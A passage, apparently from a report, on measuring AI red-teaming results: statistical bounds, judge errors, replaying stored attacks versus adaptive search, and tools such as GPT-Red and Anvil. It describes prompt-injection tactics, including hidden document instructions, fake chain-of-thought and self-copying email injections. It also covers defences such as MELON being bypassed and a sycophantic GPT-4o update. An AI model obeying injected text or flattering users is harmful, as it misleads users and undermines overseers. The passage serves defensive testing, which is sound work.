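The bound applies only to the population of attacks from which the team randomly drew its 300 trials. If the shop sends the audit request 300 times, the bound applies to that exact sentence, on that version and with those settings. If it draws 300 attacks at random from an attack generator, the bound applies to that generator's output in general. If a tester picked the 300 attacks by hand, they do not represent any larger population. None of these bounds covers a tactic missing from the source, and estimating how many failure types remain unseen requires other methods.

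Repeats also weaken the bound. Sixty attacks sent five times each make 300 attempts, but if each attack always gives the same result, the shop has only 60 independent trials and a bound of about 5%. Even with 300 independent trials, if the judge catches only half of the successful attacks, the bound on real successes doubles from 1% to 2%.

### Attacks that work once in a hundred tries

An attack that works 1% of the time passes a single test run 99% of the time. Over 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

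1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

An attacker who can repeat a request many times may succeed with an attack that almost never works in the nightly test. If an attack works 1% of the time, the shop would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Running each of its 400 nightly cases 300 times instead of five would raise the bill from $25 to about $1,500. It would be cheaper to spread 300 attempts across a group of similar attacks. That would probably reveal a 1% success rate for the group but could still miss one rare weakness within it.

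Many unstable cases succeed more often than that. Among the harmful requests that Larsen's small models answered at least once, the median expected number of tries before the first success was two.

Larsen recommends one to ten samples per request, depending on the temperature, so that the test usually agrees with the majority verdict over a larger set. This is useful for describing a model's typical behaviour but less suitable for security, because an attack that works eight times in 20 gets a majority verdict of "resisted" even though an attacker would need only two or three tries on average. The shop should record the number of successes rather than the majority verdict.

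### False alarms from many checks

Testing many categories of attack separately makes false alarms likely. If the shop makes 20 independent checks at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of checks, so a team checking 20 categories would require a p-value below 0.0025 for each. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the checks are related. The shop's result of 0.04 would not count as significant if it came from one of those categories.

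Alternatively, Kübler and colleagues simulate how bad the worst category would look by chance and compare the real worst category with that result. They found this most powerful when a single category had deteriorated. Pooling all the categories into one test was better at detecting a small decline across many of them.

A third option is to confirm each alarm with a fresh run. If nothing has changed and the runs vary independently, a check raises two false alarms in a row only 0.25% of the time. Across 20 checks, the chance of any confirmed false alarm falls to about 5%. The shop needs a second run only when the first raises an alarm.

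### How often are judges wrong?

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. The success rates in this table follow from Gao's figures:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
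| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A team that replaced the HarmBench classifier with Qwen2.5-3B would see the success rate fall from 53% to 3% on the same responses. The three general-purpose models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a large current model would probably do better. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because its developers had assembled these responses to validate it.

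Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision to remove false alarms. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44%, close to the human-judged rate, because that classifier misses almost no successful attacks. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the reported rate is already far too low, and the correction would lower it further.

Gao then added a one-sentence refusal to the start of harmful responses that the judges had correctly flagged. This changed the three general-purpose models' verdicts in 39–88% of cases, but the classifier's in only 0.4%. If an update makes a chatbot apologise before complying, a team using a weak judge could mistake the change for an improvement.

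*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which collected 6,642 human labels, reports worse results for judges. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, the judges it tested were right only slightly more often than a coin toss. They included the HarmBench classifier, which had scored 90% in Gao's test. Much of the gap probably arises because the study labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removes most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The result is a good reason to check the responses that judges flag, though it does not mean that judges misclassify half of a typical suite.

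False alarms also build up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 100 tries at one goal have a 63% chance of producing at least one false "success" even when the attack never works. Schwinn and colleagues studied an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, its reported success rate was the highest of the attacks tested, but it fell to the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict.

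Human graders also make mistakes. When two readers checked 80 of Gao's altered responses, they disagreed on five, and in two of those the added refusal had misled one of them. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise writing the scoring rules before testing starts. Their graders rate how harmful a request is before reading the response, because a harmless answer can make the request look innocent. They work for Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, but the advice takes little effort to follow. A pass-or-fail verdict is also a safer basis for a release gate than a finer score. Zhang and colleagues found that models reviewing one another's verdicts largely agreed on whether a test had failed, but agreed less on how serious the risk was.

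Judge errors matter most when few attacks succeed. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of refusals would report ten successes in 500 attacks even if none had worked, and ten is the number reported for the shop's old version. Someone should therefore read all 30 flagged responses from the two versions, which takes two and a half hours at five minutes each. Reading a sample of the responses the judge passed would show whether it misses real failures.

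### When can success rates be compared at all?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. A large sample cannot make up for failing either condition.

An earlier study of Llama 2 shows how the first condition can fail. It reported an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack counted as successful if at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the older one got only one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In a separate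 study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model, and many others had scored below 60%. Some of those jailbreaks may have succeeded largely because of the number of tries.

The choice of requests can undermine the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from the same study. Answering one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, answering seven might have, and answering the other two clearly would not have. A high success rate on such requests is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

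The judge may also make different errors on different systems. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

where TPR (the true positive rate) is another name for the judge's recall, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, both with *α* = 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if its TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first system and 90% and 30% on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful content, an error that was rare with other models.

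Kaplan expects a consistent judge's errors to cancel when a team compares two versions, and the formula shows how far they do. If TPR and FPR are the same for both versions, the reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true rise of 10 points appears as 8. A consistent judge therefore doesn't create a false regression on average, but it can make a real one harder to detect.

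A team comparing two versions of its own chatbot can usually meet the first condition easily, because it controls the attacks, the number of tries and the settings. Rates published by different developers rarely share all three, so a lower rate from one company is weak evidence that its model is safer.

### Missed regressions and blocked releases

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real regressions. Suppose the update has weakened the chatbot, so that each changed result has a 75% chance of being a new failure. With 20 changed results, McNemar's test detects the regression 62% of the time at the 5% level, but 9% of the time at the 0.0025 threshold for 20 checks. If runs vary independently, requiring two separate runs to each reach the 5% level would detect the regression about 38% of the time, with no more false alarms than the 0.0025 threshold.

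More attacks reduce both kinds of error. With 80 changed results in the same proportions, even the strict threshold would detect the regression more than 90% of the time. But halving the smallest change a test can reliably detect takes four times as many independent questions. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, so "no significant change" on a set that small is weak evidence that the model hasn't regressed.

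The team also has to decide what happens when the evidence is weak. McNemar's test starts by assuming that nothing has changed, so a team with little data will usually release the model. With 20 attacks, for example, three new failures and no new passes are not statistically significant (p = 0.25). *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that the failure rate is at or above the permitted limit, and certifies a model only if the data make that unlikely. Under this approach, 20 attacks with no failures would not be enough to certify a model against a 5% limit, because the upper bound on the failure rate is still 14%.

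Feng and colleagues' method also allows for judge error. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of refusals. A chatbot exactly at the limit would then have a reported rate of 9.25%. The team has to set a threshold lower than 9.25% because it knows the judge's error rates only from a sample of human labels. With 10,000 judged responses, plus human labels for 100 successful attacks and 100 refusals, the reported rate must be below about 5.8%. A chatbot would typically meet that threshold only if its true rate were about 1%. Labelling 1,000 refusals instead of 100 would raise the threshold to about 8%, which corresponds to a true rate of 3.6%. With few labels, the method therefore blocks many safe releases to protect users from unsafe ones.

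For leaks of customer data, the shop has good reason to demand this kind of proof, because a delayed update harms it much less than exposed orders. For mildly rude replies, it could release the update unless the tests show a clear deterioration. Blocking an update too readily also reduces safety when the update contains a security fix.

A temporary hold is often better than an immediate decision. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies this idea to fact-checking verdicts. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person. This can limit the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives, provided that new cases resemble the labelled examples used to set up the method, but new attacks may not resemble them. The shop could likewise hold an update with a p-value of 0.04 for a day while it reruns the changed attacks and someone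 reads the responses. A confirmed leak of another customer's order would block the update whatever the p-value.

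## Does replaying known attacks reveal new kinds of failure?

Static replay can unexpectedly show that an old failure has returned, as happened with the audit request when the shop's supplier updated the model. It can also show that a stored attack works for the first time. For example, if the shop's chatbot once failed to decode an encoded request, a more capable model might decode the same text and obey it. Google saw something similar when role-play injections worked better on Gemini 2.0 Flash than on its weaker predecessor. Teams should therefore store promising failed attacks as well as successful ones.

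Replay tests only tactics that someone has already stored. Each case fixes the wording, the tactic and the point of entry in advance, so only the model's behaviour can be new. The scoring rule can still miss new behaviour. For example, a rule that checks only for leaked orders would miss an unauthorised refund.

### The pesticide paradox

Software testers have known about this limit since at least 1990, when the software-testing writer Boris Beizer wrote that every method of finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method cannot catch (quoted in full in PractiTest's *The Pesticide Paradox*). Testers now call this the "pesticide paradox." ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the study guide for a software-testing certificate, lists the idea as "Tests wear out" and advises testers to change old tests and write new ones. It makes an exception for automated regression testing,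 where repeating the same test can still be useful.

The name is slightly misleading because software bugs do not develop resistance. In a comment on Google Testing Blog's *The plague of repetitiveness* (2009), Regi John argued that repeated tests find fewer bugs because they have already cleared the bugs from the code they cover. Another commenter, Peter Williams, reported that varied tests had always found more bugs than fixed ones in mature code. These are anecdotes, but the explanation is plausible. Developers fix the bugs that repeated tests expose, so the remaining bugs are elsewhere.

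A repaired flaw is more likely to return in a language model than in ordinary software, because further training can shift weights throughout the model, whereas a programmer usually changes only a few files. That is how training on 100 harmless examples could undo a model's refusals. It is therefore worth repeating attacks that failed last month. But unlike software bugs, a model's weaknesses can stop showing up in particular tests because developers train models on known attacks. A test suite can then reach saturation while attacks outside it still work.

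### How well do old attacks work on new models?

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. An automated search ran three times against each model, making about 10,000 attempts per run. It sorted the attacks into 288 cells by strategy, encoding and type of harm, and kept the best one in each cell. Mitra then replayed the attacks kept from each generation against the other three.

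Only between 1.4% and 7.9% of the old attacks drew a harmful response from a different model generation. The attacks found against Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, where a new search reached 12.3%. A team that only replayed its old attacks would have thought Gemma 4 much safer than it was. Part of this gap was inevitable, because the search had tuned each collection of attacks to one model and to the judge's mistakes about that model, while each attack was tried only once during replay.

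Mitra also sent 400 fixed prompts to each model without any search:

| Attack success rate | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New search against this model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| 400 fixed prompts | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

The fixed prompts detected the rise and fall in vulnerability that Mitra writes static benchmarks would miss entirely. The number of successful prompts more than doubled, from about 21 on Gemma 2 to about 45 on Gemma 3. The two-sample test from the previous section gives a p-value of about 0.002 for that change. With only three searches per model, the search results could not have reached a p-value below 0.10. Replay therefore gave stronger evidence that vulnerability had increased, although it greatly understated how vulnerable Gemma 3 was.

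The scoring rule affected the results as much as the attacks did. When Mitra replayed old attacks on Gemma 3, 44–46% of the responses were not refusals, but the judge considered most of those harmless. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have made it seem that nearly half of the old attacks still worked. The judge was a small model, and a larger one confirmed only 34 of the 46 "harmful" verdicts it checked.

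Old prompts can also start working on newer commercial models. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had people rate how two generations of models responded to the same 726 adversarial prompts written by professional red-teamers. Half of the prompts included images. GPT-4o gave harmful responses to 4–7% of the prompts, depending on whether they included images, and GPT-5 to 26–27%. For Claude Sonnet, the rate rose from under 3% with version 3.5 to 19–20% with version 4.5. Mistral's Pixtral improved but remained the most vulnerable of the four families, and Alibaba's Qwen barely changed.

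If those rates are right, at least a fifth of the prompts worked on GPT-5 after failing on GPT-4o. But the size of the change is uncertain. The paper's summary gives overall increases of 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, which don't match its rates for each model. Seventeen people rated the first generation and 12 rated the second, so some of the rise may reflect different raters. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which gave the raters more text to object to. Asking the second group to rate a sample of the old responses would have helped separate these explanations.

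Neither study shows replay revealing a new kind of harm. Ford and colleagues had chosen their three categories (illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour) before the first test, so the second test could only show an increase or decrease in each.

### Replay against adaptive search: the CART study

Microsoft Research's CART study, from September 2026, compares replay and adaptive search directly. It draws on 4,090 stored cases in three families:

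- **Frontier** has 76 cases, mostly from public catalogues of threats to AI systems.
- **JAH** has 760 cases from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AgentHarm, three public benchmarks of harmful requests.
- **Agentic** has 3,254 attacks on models that use simulated tools.

In the replay arm, Zhang and colleagues sent stored prompts to seven models unchanged. In the adaptive arm, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote new tests, basing some on the stored cases. Each search ran for 1,000 rounds on Frontier and JAH, and for 3,200 on Agentic. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged both arms by the same criteria.

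The adaptive system first tests each of 12 risk categories once. After that, it usually picks a category by a weighted lottery called Thompson sampling. For a category with *n* tests and *f* failures so far, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1)

and then tests the category with the highest draw. After 20 tests with ten failures, the draw averages 50%. After 20 tests without a failure, it averages less than 5%. A category with few tests has widely varying draws, so it still gets an occasional turn.

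Adaptive search produced a higher failure rate than replay in all three families, for every model with replay results. On Frontier, the gap was widest where replay had found almost no failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini and GLM-5.2 were especially sensitive to search, while Claude held up comparatively well. On JAH, Claude looked robust under replay but much less so under search, and GLM's failure rate rose by 15.07 percentage points. Grok 4.3's failure rate rose less because the stored prompts had already exposed much of its weakness. The gap between search and replay was largest on Agentic, where replay found almost no failures in any model and search found a substantial number in all of them.

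But search missed some of what replay found. The next table gives average risk scores on JAH for the three abilities that both arms tested in every model. Scores range from 0 for a harmless response to 5 for the worst failure. Each cell gives the score under search, then under replay.

| Model | Judgement in specialist fields | Following the right instructions | Using tools within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
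| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.06 / 0.17 | 1.60 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.07 / 0.53 | 2.85 / 1.41 | 1.19 / 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.56 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.45 | 1.17 / 0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.01 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.99 / 0.35 | 1.22 / 0.39 | 1.15 / 1.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.87 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.52 | 0.00 / 0.12 |

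Replay found more risk than search in eight of the 21 comparisons. In the last column, it found some risk in four models where search found none. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of tests behind each score, so the small differences may be noise. But we would expect this pattern if the search used its tests on other attacks. A team that replaced its stored suite with adaptive search could miss failures it already knew about.

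Concentrating on weak areas also inflates the search's failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails 30% of tests in one category and 2% in another. Testing both equally gives a failure rate of 16%. A search that sends 90% of its tests to the weaker category will have a failure rate of about 27%, although the chatbot is the same and the search has found no new type of failure. In one 99-round run of CART, two categories received 58 of the 87 tests after the first pass.

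The result depends heavily on the attacker too. In a separate experiment on the Frontier cases, with Gemini as judge throughout, Kimi K2.6 failed 4.1% of the stored prompts, 9.7% of the tests when Claude ran the search, and 77.0% when GPT-5.5 did. With different judges, its failure rate on stored prompts stayed between 0% and 5.5%. Replay is therefore much better for comparing versions of a model, even though it misses most of what a strong attacker can find.

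On Agentic, most of the tests and failures concerned malicious tool registration, in which an agent accepts a dangerous tool from an untrusted source. Hundreds of variants of that attack may reveal little more than the first few. On JAH, the search often exposed invented facts, unwarranted confidence and refusals of harmless requests, whereas the stored prompts mainly tested for harmful compliance. But much of that variety came from the list of 12 risks that the researchers gave the search, and a team could write fixed tests for the same risks.

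Zhang and colleagues describe one pair of tests from each family, which helps to show what adaptation adds:

- **Frontier.** A model refused to approve a software plugin that would send users' full prompts to an outside service. The search moved the decision to a legal department with a deadline and asked for a one-row answer. The model noted that it could not verify the plugin, and approved it anyway.
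- **JAH.** A model refused to help someone harass a person by reporting their social media photos to their employer. When the search presented the same plan as an unfinished programming task, the model wrote the code for the last step.
- **Agentic.** The stored prompt openly described a malicious tool, and the agent rejected it. The search instead hid the instruction in a document that the user wanted summarised, and the agent registered the tool. A filter then blocked the agent's reply, so a judge that read only the reply would have missed the failure.

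In each pair, the unwanted behaviour stayed the same while the tactic changed, and in the Agentic pair the point of entry also changed. These changes were new compared with the stored prompts, but the researchers already knew of them, since their library of 12 attack strategies included false authority and instructions hidden in documents. The study is therefore good evidence that search finds ways around a defence that passes the stored test, but weaker evidence that it invents unknown tactics.

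The size of CART's advantage is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and did not repeat the searches with matched random seeds. However, the direction of the result fits other work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites a separate tool, ASTRAL, whose automatically generated tests exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than static suites.

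### Defences that passed fixed tests

A low success rate on stored attacks can badly overstate a defence's strength. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

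The defences worked in different ways. Two added text to the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's task. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, the benchmark for tool-using agents, succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Another defence, MetaSecAlign, trained the model to ignore injected instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Filters did little better. Three of the four tested let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

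A defence called MELON used a hidden check that ran the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raised an alarm if the agent made the same tool calls both times. The search got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it worked, and 95% of the time once the attacker had a description of the method.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and chose the method they expected to work best against each defence. The jump from 1% to 95% therefore reflects greater effort as well as adaptation. The original claims are still undermined, because a real attacker can also make an effort. The researchers read the attacks that the automated scoring had marked as successful to check that they had actually worked.

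Most of these attacks relied on old ideas. Some imitated messages from the system, and others presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task. The researchers found no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without the added prompt text. The defences had blocked particular examples of a tactic without stopping the tactic itself, just as the shop's fix might block the word "audit" but not "compliance review".

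Nasr and colleagues conclude that small static tests give a false sense of security. This is a strong objection to using a stored suite to certify a new defence, but a weaker one to regression testing, because the suite can detect that a chatbot has become less secure even if it can't show that the chatbot is secure. If the stored attacks succeeded 1% of the time last week and succeed 10% of the time today, something has probably gone wrong, even if many other attacks would also have worked last week.

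### The test that did not exist: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a model that passed its tests and then failed in use. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

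OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The update then passed the checks before launch. Automated evaluations of ability and behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, which does not include the model flattering an ordinary user.

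Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and its favourable measurements, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

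OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time, its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Replaying every jailbreak the company had stored would probably have made no difference, because the unwanted behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations, without an attacker.

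The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards, the company said it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process
- let problems of behaviour, such as deception or personality, block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative
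- give more weight to testing by hand
- let some users try certain updates early, if they choose to.

Replay could not have found the sycophancy problem the first time, but once the new evaluations exist, replay can test every later version for it with little effort.

OpenAI has also begun to replay ordinary conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it piloted a check that used recent user conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, with identifying details removed. The new model wrote its own final reply to each conversation, and an automated system labelled the results. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.5, using conversations from GPT-5.4 Thinking.

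This covers situations that no red-teamer would think to store, but OpenAI acknowledges that usage changes over time and that the original context is hard to reconstruct. It also depends on what the labels cover. In April 2025, a system that labelled only disallowed content could have processed thousands of sycophantic replies without flagging them.

### Regressions that stored tests have caught

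The clearest public examples come from OpenAI's system cards. In the card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI compared three models on its standing set of difficult prompts. The figures are the share of responses that did not break the company's policies.

| Type of content | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
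| Graphic violence | 88.9% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.2% | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |

The rate of disallowed responses about sexual content nearly doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, from 7.4% to 13.4%. OpenAI reported this and worse results on self-harm as regressions, but said that the declines on graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour had low statistical significance. A single average would have hidden much of this decline, because the model improved considerably on non-violent illicit behaviour. OpenAI still released GPT-5.3 Instant, after its tests with live users showed no increase in problems.

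OpenAI found a significant difference between the later GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant only in the sexual content and gore categories. The company added another safeguard to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users.

A nearly saturated test can still reveal a regression. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 99.8% of attacks on one of OpenAI's prompt-injection tests, while GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3%. Failures thus rose from 2 in 1,000 to 37 in 1,000. Thezvi argues that 99.8% is far too high for a realistic test. That is a fair criticism if the score is supposed to measure security, but the test still showed that the newer model had become worse at resisting these attacks.

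These examples concern whole categories of prompts. It is much harder to find public cases in which a team blocked one particular attack, replayed it later and found that it worked again. Their scarcity is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a company that catches an old fault before release has little reason to announce it.

One argument for replay is its low cost, which is $25 a night for the shop. Replay also checks the audit request every time, whereas an adaptive search might test only refunds that night. The stored case preserves what the original tester learned, so the shop can still check for the leak after that person has left.

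## Do automated attackers that adapt find new kinds of failure?

Automated attackers now find working attacks that human testers miss, and at least once have found a tactic their developers had never seen. There is much less evidence that they find new kinds of unwanted behaviour, largely because people still choose the goals and define what counts as success.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

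An adaptive attacker uses each of the target model's replies to plan its next attempt. Some are ordinary language models instructed to do this, and they learn only from the current conversation or from notes on earlier ones. Developers train others with reinforcement learning to repeat whatever earned a reward.

That training encourages an attacker to use the same tactic every time. If false claims of authority succeed 60% of the time, translated requests 40%, and requests split into small pieces 30%, an attacker rewarded only for success should always claim authority. It will succeed more often than one that uses all three tactics equally, which would succeed 43% of the time, but the shop will learn about only one weakness. An attacker rewarded only for variety can produce endless unusual messages that achieve nothing.

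Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, described OpenAI's attempt to reward success and variety together. A simplified reward shows why the balance is difficult:

reward = success rate + *λ* × difference from past attacks

The difference runs from 0 for a repeat to 1 for something completely new, and *λ* sets how much variety is worth. Repeating the authority claim always earns 0.6. The table shows what the alternatives earn:

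| *λ* | New tactic that works 30% of the time | New but useless text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

At 0.2, the attacker keeps claiming authority. At 0.5, it does best by switching to a new tactic that works. At 0.7, useless text scores higher than a proven attack, so an attacker that can't find another working tactic will drift toward writing nonsense.

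Beutel and colleagues also varied the attacker's goals. OpenAI's examples were getting the model to give advice on stealing a car and on building a bomb. Each goal had its own scoring rule, so the attacker could not earn the reward for one goal by getting an answer to another.

Today's automated attackers are far stronger, but what they find still depends on how their developers measure variety. A measure that compares whole texts would rate an attack about car theft and one about bombs as very different, even if both use the same tactic, such as a false claim of authority.

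### GPT‑Red and the fake chain of thought

By December 2025, OpenAI was testing the ChatGPT Atlas browser agent, which clicks and types on web pages for the user, with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the aim as finding and patching weaknesses before criminals use them. Training GPT‑Red, which the company announced in July 2026, was a much larger effort that used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour.

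OpenAI trained GPT‑Red, an automated attacker, by self-play against a varied group of defending models that learn at the same time. GPT‑Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defenders earn a reward for both resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they can't earn it by refusing everything.

Self-play reduces the attacker's reward for repeating a tactic. Once the defenders learn to reject false claims of authority, for example, that tactic's success rate might fall from 60% to 5%, and translation would become the attacker's best option. Training against several defenders also makes it harder for the attacker to rely on one model's quirks.

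However, GPT‑Red can vary only its wording and tactics, because people fix the point of entry and the unwanted behaviour in advance. OpenAI built each scenario with a threat model that specifies what GPT‑Red controls, such as a web page banner or part of a file, and what counts as success.

OpenAI compared GPT‑Red with human red-teamers on its own copy of a 2025 prompt-injection challenge by Dziemian and colleagues. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT‑Red's training. GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

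This is strong evidence that GPT‑Red can attack unfamiliar systems, though the size of the gap depends partly on how many tries each side had. GPT‑Red could have reached 84% by adapting a single tactic to most of the scenarios, so the result is not evidence that it found new tactics.

Better evidence of novelty comes from an early version of GPT‑Red, which found what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks. OpenAI's team had never seen this class of attack before, according to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026). Many current models write a chain of thought, a series of working notes, before they answer. The attack adds text that looks like part of those notes, and the model treats a false conclusion as something it has already checked. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

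That makes the fake chain of thought a new tactic, at least to the people who know OpenAI's models best. Under a broad definition, it is also a variant of an old one. Some attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study imitated system messages, and a fake chain of thought likewise exploits a model's tendency to rely on text that seems to come from a reliable source. But a model that has learned to ignore fake system messages may still act on a fake chain of thought, so a team would need separate test cases for each.

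OpenAI also tried GPT‑Red on a real vending machine in its office, which an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs runs. GPT‑Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals:

- cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents
- ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for 50 cents
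- cancelling another customer's order.

This result matters to the shop because its chatbot could cause similar losses if it handled refunds. The result also shows that attacks developed on a simulation can work on the real system. But OpenAI's testers had already thought of all three kinds of harm.

In a smaller test on ten data-theft tasks held out from training, GPT‑Red stole data from a coding agent in more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did when instructed to attack, and it used fewer tokens. This suggests that GPT‑Red's specialised training adds to what a strong model can already do, though the sample is small.

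### Attacks that copy themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that copy themselves and compared them to a computer worm. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, gives the date as 25 September and reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

In the simplest example, an email contains a hidden instruction to quote the whole message in any reply. The recipient's assistant follows it, so the reply carries the instruction to the next person, whose assistant may do the same. In another, a fake system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete the report it was preparing and copy the attack into a file.

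A suite that checked only for leaked data could miss this behaviour, so it is new at the fourth level compared with such a suite. But people borrowed the idea from computer worms, and the automated attacker worked out how to make it happen. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press account, quotes OpenAI's explanation that its researchers had added a training goal that required an injection to also make the model repeat the injection.

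The same account describes a longer attack through the messaging service Slack, in which a series of apparently relevant messages led an agent away from its user's task. GPT-5.5 found this attack while running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and the target was also GPT-5.5. A capable general model can therefore also find such attacks once someone gives it the goal.

### Anvil against the bug bounties

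Anthropic published its automated attacker, Anvil, in November 2026. Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel against a model and its safety classifiers. Researchers can suggest starting tactics, such as splitting a request over several messages or using a foreign language, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press account of the company's report. Each session then adapts to the target's replies.

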